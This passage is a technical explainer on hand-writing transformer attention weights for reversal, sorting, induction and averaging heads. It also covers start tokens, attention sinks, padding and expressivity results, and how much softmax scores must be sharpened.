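Reversal is a reflection of the circle instead of a rotation:

$$c(b-i) = \begin{bmatrix} \cos b\theta & \sin b\theta \\ \sin b\theta & -\cos b\theta \end{bmatrix} c(i)$$

Head M reads position $5-i$ from position $i$. If its five positions, 0 to 4, are evenly spaced around a circle, $5\theta$ is a full turn, so the matrix only flips the sign of the sine.

The running example stores positions as one-hot vectors, because head C will need them. On those five dimensions, head M's selector is

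$$P_M = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Rows stand for the position that reads and columns for the position it reads from, both numbered from 0. The top row makes BOS read itself, which completes the permutation. Any other choice would also work, because the result at position 0 does not matter. Setting $W_Q = P_M$ and $W_K = I$ on the position dimensions, with zeros for the token dimensions, gives exactly these scores. The matrix has rank 5, so the queries and keys need five dimensions.

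Two are enough with the scores $2(5-i)j - j^2$. The stream doesn't have to store $j$ and $j^2$ for this, because a matrix can read them off the one-hot vector:

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} 5&4&3&2&1\\ 1&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix} \qquad W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0&2&4&6&8\\ 0&-1&-4&-9&-16 \end{bmatrix}$$

Column $i$ of $W_Q$ is the query $(5-i, 1)$, and column $j$ of $W_K$ is the key $(2j, -j^2)$. Their product is

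$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{bmatrix} 0&9&16&21&24\\ 0&7&12&15&16\\ 0&5&8&9&8\\ 0&3&4&3&0\\ 0&1&0&-3&-8 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the rows for positions 1 to 4, the highest scores are 16, 9, 4 and 1. They fall in columns 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same positions that $P_M$ selects, and the second-highest score in each row is exactly 1 lower. The only difference is that BOS now reads position 4. The score matrix has rank 2 because every score is a dot product of two-dimensional vectors. Its rank would still be 2 for a thousand positions, where the permutation matrix has rank 1,000.

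If the length $n$ varies, the target becomes $n+1-i$. A query matrix can compute this from $n$ and $i$ when the stream stores both as plain numbers, so the same weights reverse inputs of any length once an earlier head has found $n$. One-hot and circular codes need a feed-forward layer to combine $n$ with $i$ first, because each length requires a different permutation matrix or reflection. Li and colleagues give a rule for changing an address that is already in hashed form. If $\phi(v) = (s_1, s_2, -s_1, -s_2)$, the hash of $av+b$ is the layer norm of

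$$(as_1 + bs_2,\; s_2,\; -(as_1+bs_2),\; -s_2)$$

Setting $a = 1$ shifts the address by $b$, and $a = -1$ with $b = 5$ gives head M's reversal.

### Sorting by a computed target

Sorting is also a permutation, but it depends on the tokens, so no fixed matrix on positions can produce it. In the RASP sorting program, output position $i$ looks for the token whose target $t_j$ equals $i$, so the computed number is on the key side:

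$$s_{ij} = 2i\,t_j - t_j^2$$

For the earlier input 7, 2, 5 and its targets 3, 1, 2, the scores, with rows for output positions 1 to 3 and columns for the three input tokens, are

$$\begin{bmatrix} -3&1&0\\ 3&3&4\\ 9&5&8 \end{bmatrix}$$

Position 1 reads the second token, position 2 reads the third, and position 3 reads the first, with a gap of 1 at every position. The key must include $t_j^2$, which no matrix can compute from $t_j$, so the feed-forward layer that computes the target must also compute its square. It can do this exactly for whole numbers up to a fixed limit by joining the correct values with straight lines.

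The model in Leviathan's booklet sorts without computing targets. It outputs the numbers one at a time, and at each step the head finds the next larger number in the input. Each number gets a query and a key, placed so that the query for $i$ is closest to the key for $i+1$, then to the key for $i+2$, and so on. One layer with one head and six dimensions is enough. But the distance between neighbouring keys halves with each number, so in 32-bit arithmetic the model handles only 28 different numbers. Computing the targets requires an extra head and an extra layer, but keeps the gap from shrinking.

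### Reading the previous token with two heads

Yang and colleagues also build a previous-token lookup from a much simpler position code, the single number $(-1)^i$. They use a causal mask and rightmost-hard attention, which breaks ties by choosing the latest visible position.

One head has a constant query of 1 and the key $(-1)^j$. All even positions tie for the highest score, so the head reads the latest even position. From an odd position $i$, that is $i-1$, as intended. From an even position, it is $i$ itself. Another head uses the key $-(-1)^j$ and reads the latest odd position, so it is right exactly where its partner is wrong. On the tokens x, a, c, x, without a start token, the two heads return the following:

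| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Latest even position holds | (none) | a | **a** | x |
| Latest odd position holds | x | **x** | c | **c** |

Bold marks the correct answers. Position 1 has no earlier token, so the model has to detect this case separately and return zero.

Neither head stays silent when it is wrong. Attention weights always sum to 1, and the output matrix is the same at every position, so both heads write something everywhere. They therefore write to separate dimensions, and a feed-forward layer picks one result according to the position's parity. Let $p$ be 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones, $u$ the value from the latest odd position and $w$ the value from the latest even position. The layer computes

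$$\mathrm{ReLU}(p + u - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(w - p)$$

At an even position this is $u + \mathrm{ReLU}(w-1)$, and at an odd one it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-1) + w$. The unwanted term vanishes only if the values lie between 0 and 1, which is why the construction requires bounded values. A matrix alone could not make this choice, because it would have to multiply a value by the parity. (There is a shortcut for this particular pair of heads. Their sum is always the previous value plus the current one, so a later layer could subtract the current value instead. This works everywhere except at position 1.)

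The construction needs only one bounded number for the position, but it relies on tied scores. Softmax would average all the tied positions, so the designer has to add a small bonus that increases with position. With a bonus of $-1/j$, position 100 scores only about 0.0002 higher than position 98. If the mask also hides the current position, one head is enough, because any scores that increase from left to right are highest at $i-1$ among the visible positions.

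### Two ways to build an induction head

An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the input. If the current token is x, and an earlier x came just before an a, the head predicts a. In the running example, from the x at position 4, the head should find the x at position 1 and return the a at position 2. The exercises from the Transformer Circuits Thread build an induction head in two ways, each with two heads in successive layers.

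The pointer-arithmetic version works on position codes.

1. The first head looks for an earlier copy of the current token. Its score is high for equal tokens, minus $\beta$ times a term that is high for equal positions. Without that penalty the head would also find the current token itself. With one-hot codes and $\beta = 1$, position 1 scores 1 from position 4, while position 4 scores 0.
2. The same head copies the position code it finds there into an empty subspace. Position 4 now holds a pointer to position 1.
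3. The second head moves the pointer one place to the right and uses it as its query. With sine-cosine codes this is the rotation from above, in the opposite direction. The keys are ordinary position codes, so the head reads position 2 and returns a.

The version with previous-token copying moves token codes instead.

1. The first head, at every position, copies the previous token into an empty subspace. Position 2 now holds its own token, a, and a copy of x.
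2. The second head uses the current token as its query and the copied tokens as its keys. From position 4, the query x matches the copy of x at position 2, and the head returns that position's own token, a.

Yang and colleagues give this construction with one-hot tokens, but they swap the labels on the query and key formulas.

The two versions fail differently when the current token has occurred more than once. In the input ACABDACDCA, the last A has earlier copies at positions 1, 3 and 6. If positions are plain numbers and attention splits evenly among ties, the pointer is the average of 1, 3 and 6, which is about 3.3. The second head looks one place to the right, at 4.3, so it reads position 4 and returns B. Either of the usual rules would give C, which followed A most recently and most often. With previous-token copying, the second head averages the tokens that followed A and gets two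 thirds C and one third B. In both versions, the head that compares tokens needs a small bonus for later positions to select only the most recent match.

Previous-token copying also doesn't need positions to be in the residual stream. Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, just before the model multiplies them. The scores can therefore depend on the distance between two positions, but the stream that $W_V$ reads contains no position code. The first head of the pointer-arithmetic version would have no position code to copy, unless earlier layers had worked out the positions and written them to the stream. Previous-token copying still works because it uses positions only to determine where the first head attends.

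The extra layer is hard to avoid. Hampe and colleagues study a similar task, finding the value that belongs to a given key in a list of pairs. If each key is at the same position as its value, one head with a four-dimensional stream is enough. The query position also matches its own query and takes half the attention, but its value is zero, so the designer doubles $W_V$ to compensate. If each value is instead at the position after its key, the size of a single layer, measured as heads times dimensions times bits of precision, must grow at least in proportion to $N \log N$ for a vocabulary of $N$ tokens. Two layers with one head each and a constant number of dimensions are enough. The first head brings each key and its value to one position, as the first head does in an induction head built on previous-token copying.

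### The selector for head C

Head C has to give equal weight to every position from 1 to $i$. On the one-hot position dimensions, its query-key product is

$$S^C = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0&0\\ 0&1&1&1&0\\ 0&1&1&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

This is the usual lower-triangular matrix that selects every position up to and including the current one, with the first column set to zero so that no position selects BOS. The designer can set $W_Q = (S^C)^{\top}$ and $W_K = I$, so that each selected position scores 1 and the others score 0. The scores in the top row are all equal, so BOS averages over the whole input, which is harmless.

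The compression that worked for head M fails here because of the ties. Suppose another matrix also gives the selected positions in each row the same top score. Subtracting each row's top score from every entry in that row leaves zeros at the selected positions and negative numbers elsewhere. With the columns in the order 2, 3, 4, 0, rows 1 to 4 then form a triangular matrix with negative numbers on the diagonal, which has rank 4. The subtraction changes the rank by at most 1, so the original matrix has rank at least 3. For $n$ tokens after BOS, the same argument gives a rank of at least $n-1$, so head C's queries and keys need at least $n-1$ dimensions.

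A causal mask would remove this overhead. It hides everything to the right, so the head would only have to exclude BOS. A single dimension with a key of 0 for BOS and 1 for every other token would be enough. But transformers normally apply the same mask to all heads, so head M could no longer read position 4 from position 1.

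## Start tokens and padding

Heads M and C always have a position to attend to, but many heads do not. Suppose a head should return, for each number in the input 7, 2, 5, the average of all smaller numbers. The answer is 3.5 for the 7 and 2 for the 5, but no number is smaller than the 2. In RASP, the selector row for the 2 has no yes entries. A real head cannot attend to nothing, because softmax weights sum to 1. All three positions score 0 from the 2, so each gets a third of the attention and the head returns about 4.7. DeepMind notes in the compiler's documentation that softmax gives the same weights for a row that selects nothing as for a row that selects everything.

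### The start token as a default

*Tracr* therefore requires every input to begin with BOS, and a head attends to BOS when it selects nothing else. The compiler adds a bonus $\beta$ to the score of BOS before multiplying all scores by the inverse temperature of 100:

$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = 100\,(S + \beta\, u\, b^{\top})$$

Here $S$ gives selected positions a score of 1 and all others 0. The vector $u$ picks out a dimension that holds 1 at every position, and $b$ picks out the token dimension for BOS. With $\beta = 1/2$, when the query is at the 7, the 2 and the 5 score 100, while BOS scores 50 and gets a weight of about $10^{-22}$. When the query is at the 2, BOS scores 50 and everything else scores 0, so BOS gets nearly all the attention. The bonus $\beta$ should lie halfway between the scores of selected and unselected positions. For NOT, those scores are 0 and −1, so the bonus is −1/2.

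Attending to BOS amounts to doing nothing only if the value there is zero. $W_V$ must therefore ignore the BOS token's own dimension, and the dimensions it does read must be empty at position 0. Other heads can break the second condition. In the running example, the two-dimensional version of head M makes BOS read position 4, which writes an x at position 0, and head C writes 2/5 there. Both are harmless until a later head reads these results with BOS as its default. That head would then return x or 2/5 where it should return nothing. If the stored value $y$ lies between 0 and 1, a feed-forward layer can prevent this by adding

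$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(y + b^{\top}x - 1)$$

to its dimension, where $x$ is the residual stream vector. This cancels $y$ at BOS and changes nothing elsewhere.

Zero can also be a computed result, for example when a head averages several zeros. To distinguish the two cases, the head can copy the BOS token's dimension into a spare dimension, which then holds 1 when the head uses its default and 0 otherwise.

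### Counting with the start token

With $\beta = 1$ instead of 1/2, BOS ties with the selected positions and always gets an equal share of the attention. *Tracr* uses this for `selector_width`. If the value is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, a head that selects $w$ other positions returns

$$r = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

and the next feed-forward layer recovers the count as $w = 1/r - 1$. For the input 7, 2, 5, the head returns 1/3, 1 and 1/2, which gives 2, 0 and 1 smaller numbers. A ReLU layer cannot compute $1/r$ exactly for every $r$, but it only has to be right at the few values that can occur. Those values crowd together as counts grow. Counts of 99 and 100 correspond to 0.0100 and 0.0099, so a small amount of leakage can change a large count.

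Head C must average over only the selected tokens, so the same bonus would make it return 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 instead of the correct values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

A head with zero queries and keys can count positions in the same way. Under a causal mask, it returns $1/(i+1)$ at position $i$. Yang and colleagues list this as a way to get position information without a position embedding.

### Attention sinks in trained models

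Trained language models also direct much of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements of a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average and 83% in one layer.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, showed that some tasks force softmax attention to use BOS as a sink. In his task, the model must return the average of the tokens so far at a trigger token, and zero at every other position. A single attention layer that does this almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. To output zero without using BOS, $W_V$ would have to map ordinary tokens to almost nothing, but the same $W_V$ has to carry their content at the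 trigger. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights no longer have to sum to 1 and the sink is unnecessary. Models that Ran-Milo trained with each kind of attention behaved as the theory predicts.

Some heads in real models do something much like this task. Ran-Milo cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to BOS, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on ordinary text. However, the proof covers only models made entirely of attention layers. A start token is the simplest solution but not the only one, because a designer who also has feed-forward layers could let the head write something unwanted and erase it afterwards.

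Softmax may not be the only cause of sinks. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink that grows with depth in Mamba, which has no softmax attention. However, Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models.

A learned sink is also less consistent than a constructed default. Its strength varies between heads. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32 and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. In diffusion language models, which have no causal mask and refine a whole text over several steps, the sink also moves from step to step and often falls on mask tokens or spaces. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives these models a dedicated sink token, much as the compiler requires BOS.

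A sink can also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output. Under a causal mask, only sinks after the first position can collect information from other tokens, because attention never brings anything from other tokens to the first one (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025). A fixed BOS token at the first position therefore has the same content for every input, but in a pretrained model that content is generally not zero. A constructed head added to such a model needs either a $W_V$ that maps that content to zero or a different default position to attend to, such as the current position.

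### Padding the input

Models often process several inputs together, which requires them to have the same length, so shorter inputs get extra PAD tokens. This can send a head that relies on fixed positions to the wrong place. In "BOS x a PAD PAD", head M still reads position 4 from position 1 and returns PAD instead of a. Head C is unaffected because it never looks to the right. Moving the padding changes which head fails:

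| Input | Head M at x and a | Head C at x and a |
|---|---|---|
| BOS x a PAD PAD | PAD, PAD | 1, 1/2 |
| BOS PAD x a PAD | a, x | 1/2, 1/3 |
| BOS PAD PAD x a | PAD, PAD | 1/3, 1/4 |
| Correct answers | a, x | 1, 1/2 |

One fix is to compute the true length $n$ and make head M read position $n+1-i$. DeepMind's reversal program finds the length by counting all tokens. With visible padding, the counting head must select only tokens other than PAD. Here it returns 1/3, so $n = 2$, and head M reads position 2 from position 1 and position 1 from position 2. The targets for positions 3 and 4 are 0 and −1. Position 0 is BOS, and position −1 does not exist, so the head also reads BOS from position 4 by default. This works for every length but requires an extra head and layer.

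Head M needs no changes if the input is aligned so that the real tokens are centred, as in the second row of the table, because it pairs position 1 with 4 and position 2 with 3. However, head C now counts a PAD, and three real tokens cannot be centred in four positions.

To fix head C, the designer subtracts 1 from the score of every PAD, using the same kind of term that gives BOS its bonus. A selected PAD then scores 0, like any unselected position, and head C returns 1 and 1/2 on the centred input. Masks in transformer software exclude positions in the same way, using a score of minus infinity.

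Excluding padding from attention does not by itself repair head M on "BOS x a PAD PAD", because the positions the head is built to select are the ones excluded. With one-hot position codes, no remaining position matches. With the scores $2(5-i)j - j^2$, the head selects the nearest remaining position and returns a at both real tokens. The first answer is correct but the second should be x, so a test that checked only the first real token would miss the error. Padding on the right and computing the length is the safest choice for this pair of heads.

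### Padding width and depth

Padding can also make programs the same size so that they can run side by side. If head M needs two layers to handle variable lengths and head C needs only one, head C's program gets a second layer that does nothing. Yang and colleagues build such identity layers by setting the value matrix and the feed-forward weights to zero, so the layer adds only zeros to the residual stream. Without a residual connection, a feed-forward layer has to copy its input, which it can do because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

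Zeros can also pad heads of different widths, since standard implementations give every head in a layer the same number of dimensions. Head M can use two dimensions and head C uses five. Adding three rows of zeros to head M's $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leaves the query-key products unchanged, but the model now divides them by $\sqrt{5}$ instead of $\sqrt{2}$. This shrinks the score gap from 0.71 to 0.45 unless the designer scales up $W_Q$ to compensate.

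### Padding tokens as working space

Heads can write intermediate results to the positions of padding tokens. For example, padding lets head M work under a causal mask. With four padding tokens after "BOS x a c x", head M can read position $5-i$ from the padding token at position $4+i$, and head C can read positions 1 to $i$ from the same token. Both heads then write their outputs to positions 5 to 8. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, show more generally that a causally masked transformer can reproduce an unmasked one with $\ell$ layers if it has $\ell n$ padding tokens, which form one block per layer. A large extra term in the attention scores makes each block read only the block before it.

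Padding also helps with conditions on three or more positions at once (attention already compares pairs). Suppose the task is to decide whether any three of four input numbers, with repeats allowed, add up to zero. The designer adds one padding token for each of the $4^3 = 64$ ways to choose three positions. At each padding token, three heads fetch the chosen numbers and a feed-forward layer writes 1 if their sum is zero and 0 otherwise. A head in the next layer averages the results. If any choice works, the average is at least 1/64, and otherwise it is 0, so a threshold of 1/128 separates the two cases. Merrill and Sabharwal use $n^k$ padding tokens in this way to evaluate logical formulas with $k$ variables.

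Transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens provably recognise exactly the languages in FO-uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. "FO-uniform" means that first-order logic can describe the circuits for all input lengths. The theorem assumes average-hard attention, a causal mask, a start token, no position embeddings and a layer norm that can act on chosen dimensions. The constructions use numbers with on the order of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length.

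*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) builds the circuits more directly. Each padding token stands for a gate or a wire, and the position codes describe how the gates and wires connect. One layer copies gate values to the wires, and the next combines them at the gates those wires feed. With a constant number of bits per number, these transformers compute exactly $\mathsf{AC}^0$, which is $\mathsf{TC}^0$ without majority gates. London and Kanade prove that computing all of $\mathsf{AC}^0$ this way requires padding when the weights may differ freely between input lengths. With logarithmic precision, padded transformers can compute all of $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved that unpadded ones can't.

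Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, extend these results to both softmax and average-hard attention:

| Precision | Fixed number of layers | Layers looped about $\log^d n$ times, $d \geq 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | L-uniform $\mathsf{AC}^0$ | FO-uniform $\mathsf{AC}^d$ |
| At least logarithmic | L-uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | FO-uniform $\mathsf{TC}^d$ |

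The superscript $d$ means that circuit depth may grow like $\log^d n$, and "L-uniform" means that a program with logarithmic memory can generate the circuits. The table assumes polynomial padding and a width times precision of at least order $\log n$, beyond which extra width adds nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal had stated the looped result with L-uniform $\mathsf{TC}^d$, which is the same class as FO-uniform $\mathsf{TC}^d$ for $d \geq 1$. *Looped Transformers* (2026) uses the FO-uniform form. For softmax, the weights and temperature may depend on the input length. Svete and colleagues leave open whether one fixed softmax transformer can do the same for all lengths, and how little padding a given task needs.

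Padding adds no sequential steps, because the model processes all positions in parallel. London and Kanade prove that at constant precision, for any fixed depth, some greater depth solves more problems, even when both models have polynomial padding. However much padding the input contains, head M must still be in a later layer than the one that computes the length. Padding also cannot make up for low precision. Deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s is outside $\mathsf{AC}^0$, so a model with constant precision cannot do it with any polynomial amount of padding. Chain of thought does add sequential steps, because the model generates intermediate tokens one after another, and it is more powerful than padding under standard conjectures.

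Models may also fail to learn to use the space that padding adds. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on the even-or-odd task. With a causal mask and no padding, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Removing the mask kept accuracy nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and padding with the mask in place did better still. But without extra training labels for intermediate results, none of these models beat chance at any length. Writing the weights directly avoids this problem.

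Padding tokens can interfere with a constructed model because each one enters the softmax of every head that can see it. Merrill and Sabharwal give unwanted positions a very negative score, which excludes them completely under hard attention but still leaves them some attention under softmax. A condition on three positions in a 100-token input takes a million padding tokens, and if they all score 13.8 below the intended position, together they receive as much attention as it does.

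## Making attention sharp enough

As the padding example shows, positions that each get almost no attention can together get a large share. How much a designer must sharpen a head therefore depends on its score gap and on the number of positions it can attend to.

### Leakage in a lookup head

Suppose a head should read only position $t$, which scores at least $\gamma$ higher than any other position. The designer multiplies all scores by an inverse temperature $\beta$, usually by multiplying $W_Q$ by it. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{\beta s_t}$ gives the weight on the target:

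$$a_t = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq t} e^{-\beta(s_t-s_j)}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\beta\gamma}}$$

The leakage is $1-a_t$, which is less than $n e^{-\beta\gamma}$. Whatever weight the target loses, other positions gain, so the differences between the softmax weights and the hard-attention weights add up to twice the leakage:

$$\sum_j \left|a_j^{\text{hard}} - a_j^{\text{soft}}\right| \;\leq\; 2n\,e^{-\beta\gamma}$$

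Yang and colleagues use this bound in their cookbook to choose the factor. With $\beta = \ln(8N)/\gamma$, the bound is at most 1/4 for every length up to $N$. If the values are 0s and 1s, the head's output is then off by at most 1/4. (The error is in fact below 1/8, because the bound counts the leakage twice and such an output can be off by at most the leakage itself.) For a gap of 1, the factor is 3.7 for five positions, 9.0 for a thousand and 15.9 for a million. The factor grows only logarithmically with the maximum length, but it doubles when the gap is halved.

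Head M has a gap of 1 with both of its position codes, provided $W_Q$ already makes up for the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The target gets these weights:

| Factor $\beta$ | One-hot, 5 positions | One-hot, 1,000 positions | $j$ and $j^2$, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.003 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.974 | 0.129 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.957 | 0.9999 |

With one-hot codes, every wrong position scores exactly 1 less than the target, so they all receive the same unwanted attention weight. With $j$ and $j^2$, a position at distance $k$ scores $k^2$ less, so only the nearest neighbours receive significant unwanted weight. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the score falls by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the target, the output error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, regardless of sequence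 length.

The size of the values also matters. Some heads look up a position number instead of a 0 or 1, as the pointer-arithmetic induction head does when its positions are plain numbers. With one-hot codes, positions 1 to 1,000 and a factor of 10, looking up position 1 returns about 22.7, because 4% of the attention leaks to other positions, whose average number is about 500. With the code that uses $j$ and $j^2$, the same lookup returns 1.00005.

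### Rounding the result

When the correct values are 0s and 1s, a feed-forward layer can remove the remaining error completely. It needs two neurons per dimension:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac14\right) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac34\right)$$

The rounding layer outputs exactly 0 for inputs up to 1/4 and exactly 1 for inputs from 3/4 upwards. At position 2 of the running example, head M should return c. With a factor of 5, it outputs 0.974 for c, 0.013 for x and 0.007 each for a and BOS, and rounding leaves only c. With a thousand positions, the same factor puts only 0.129 of the attention on the target, which the layer rounds to 0, so the answer is lost. The layer needs empty dimensions for the rounded values, unless it also subtracts the unrounded ones.

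Rounding matters most in deep models. Without it, each layer can multiply an error by a constant, so the worst-case error grows exponentially with depth. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) follow every attention layer with a feed-forward layer that corrects errors of up to 1/4. This correction works because their residual stream holds only −1, 0 and 1, but it doubles the number of layers.

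Rounding to many values takes many neurons. Each ReLU neuron adds one bend to a function, and the staircase used for rounding has two bends per step, so rounding to the nearest of 1,000 whole numbers takes about 2,000 neurons in one layer. Using more layers reduces this number, but at any fixed depth the width must still grow as a power of the number of values.

### Averaging heads need equal scores

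Head C has to give several positions the same weight. If two of them differ in score by $\varepsilon$, their weights differ by a factor of $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$. At *Tracr*'s default of $\beta = 100$, a score error of 0.01 makes one weight $e \approx 2.7$ times the other. At position 2, head C should average the x at position 1 and the a at position 2 and return 1/2. If the x scores 1.01 instead of 1, the head returns 0.73. With $\beta = 10$, it would return 0.525.

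Hand-written weights can make the ties exact, and then no scaling factor breaks them. Score errors appear when a query or key depends on an earlier head that leaks, when the codes are only nearly perpendicular, or when someone trains the model further.

An averaging head also has to exclude the positions it does not select, which sets a lower limit on $\beta$. To keep leakage below $\delta$ and the weights of selected positions within a factor of $1+\eta$ of each other, it needs roughly

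$$\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{\gamma} \;\leq\; \beta \;\leq\; \frac{\ln(1+\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With a thousand positions, a gap of 1 and a tolerance of 1% for both, the factor must be at least 11.5. A suitable factor then exists only if the selected scores agree to within about 0.0009. With the default factor of 100, they must agree to within 0.0001.

These limits can rule out using the same factor for every head. In the running example, a factor of 10 would suit both heads. But if head M used the circular position code with 100 positions, the gap would be about 0.002, and a factor of 100 would give its target only a quarter of the attention. The cookbook formula gives a factor of about 3,400, at which a score error of 0.001 in head C would make one weight 30 times another. The designer can give each head a different factor because each has its own $W_Q$.

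The rounding function above does not work for head C, whose correct answers include 1/2 and 1/3. The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues instead uses a lookup head to turn an average back into a count. If position $i$ holds the average $k/i$ and the number $1/i$, the next layer can use these scores:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{2kj - j^2}{i}$$

The scores are highest at $j = k$, so the head reads position $k$ and returns its number. At position 4 of the running example, head C's answer is 1/2. The scores for positions 0 to 4 are 0, 0.75, 1, 0.75 and 0, so the lookup returns 2, the number of x's. The lookup finds the right position as long as the average is off by less than $1/(2i)$. However, the gap between the highest score and the next is only $1/i$, so the lookup's factor has to grow with length.

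### Breaking ties

A lookup head has the opposite problem when several positions tie and it should read only one, such as the most recent match. A bonus for later positions, as in the previous-token lookup, breaks the tie, but it must be small enough that a later non-match doesn't outscore a match. Suppose a head with a causal mask should read the latest x in "BOS x a c x", and scores 1 for an x and 0 for anything else. With a bonus of $j/8$, the x's at positions 1 and 4 score 1.125 and 1.5, so the last position reads the later one. Position 3 reads the x at position 1, because the c at position 3 scores only 0.375. With a bonus of $j$, that x would score 2 and the c would score 3, so position 3 would read the c instead.

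The bonus must therefore vary by less than the score gap over the whole input. Yang and colleagues use $\gamma j/n$ or $-\gamma/j$ to prefer later positions, with the signs reversed to prefer earlier ones. Such small bonuses leave little difference between neighbouring positions, so the scores need much more sharpening. The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues gives factors that keep the error below 1/4 for an original gap of 1 and values between 0 and 1:

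| Bonus | Factor | For 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| $j/(2n)$ | $6n$ | 6,000 |
| $-1/j$ | $3n^2$ | 3,000,000 |

The second bonus is useful in models that generate text from left to right, because the final length $n$ is not available to them but they can compute $1/j$ by averaging.

A tie-breaking bonus would prevent an averaging head from weighting tied positions equally. With the first bonus and its factor, each tied position gets about 20 times the weight of a tied position immediately to its left.

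### Why fixed softmax attention fades with length

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that attention must disperse as the input grows if scores stay within fixed limits. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$ after scaling, none of the $n$ positions it attends to can get a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$. The paper proves that scores do stay within fixed limits in any transformer with a finite set of input vectors, continuous layers and a fixed temperature above zero. In such a transformer, every head that attends to the whole input gives each position less than any chosen positive weight once the input is long enough.

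That length can be very large for a well-built head. Head M with one-hot codes and a factor of 100 would keep at least half its weight on the target up to about $10^{43}$ positions. The theorem doesn't apply to the code with $j$ and $j^2$, because its scores grow without limit.

Scores in trained heads span a much smaller range. When Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the range from lowest to highest score averaged 5.7 across heads. A head with that range can put at most about 7% of its attention on any one token at the end of the file. The largest range was 14.8, which still allows sharp attention at that length.

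They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Adjusting the temperature based on the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are, raised the last two figures only to 57.7% and 14.0%. Sharpening does not help when a head gives a wrong item the highest score, as the trained head sometimes did. A constructed head avoids this failure if its scores rank the positions correctly at every length.

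An older lemma by Michael Hahn (2020) limits whole transformers rather than single heads. It assumes softmax attention, weights that do not depend on the input length $n$, bounded position codes, and position-wise layers that cannot amplify small differences without limit. Under these assumptions, changing one input token changes any output by at most $O(1/n)$. This is a problem when joining constructed parts, because a later head may need an input that is clearly 0 or 1. The 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues gets around the lemma by using either position codes that grow with $n$ or a factor that grows with $n$.

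Their most general result covers any average-hard transformer without layer normalisation. Softmax can imitate it with the same weights if the factor grows like

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(n)}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}(n)}{\gamma(n)}$$

where $\gamma(n)$ is the smallest gap in any layer at length $n$ and $x_{\max}(n)$ is the largest number in the input vectors, or 1 if that is larger. The result leaves out a constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers. Published constructions have gaps of about $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or $1/n^3$. The smallest of these needs a factor on the order of $n^3 \log n$, which is about 7 billion for a thousand tokens even before the constant.

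Brösamle and Eckstein avoid such factors by keeping the gaps large. Their queries and keys contain only −1, 0 and 1, so unequal dot products differ by at least 1 and the gap is at least $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. They multiply both $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by a constant $c$, which multiplies the gap by $c^2$. For a model that rounds after every attention layer, $c$ only needs to grow like $(\log n)^{3/4}$. Sharpening does not remove every error, because a head that averages $k$ positions must assign each a weight of $1/k$, which low-precision arithmetic often cannot store exactly.

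### How fast the factor should grow

Several long-context methods multiply all attention scores by a factor that grows with the context length $n$, but the growth rate differs between methods. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives a rate of $\log n$ in a simplified model. If the factor grows much more slowly, all tokens collapse towards one direction, and if it grows much faster, they stop exchanging information. Other analyses and methods imply $\sqrt{\log n}$ or $(\log n)^2$.

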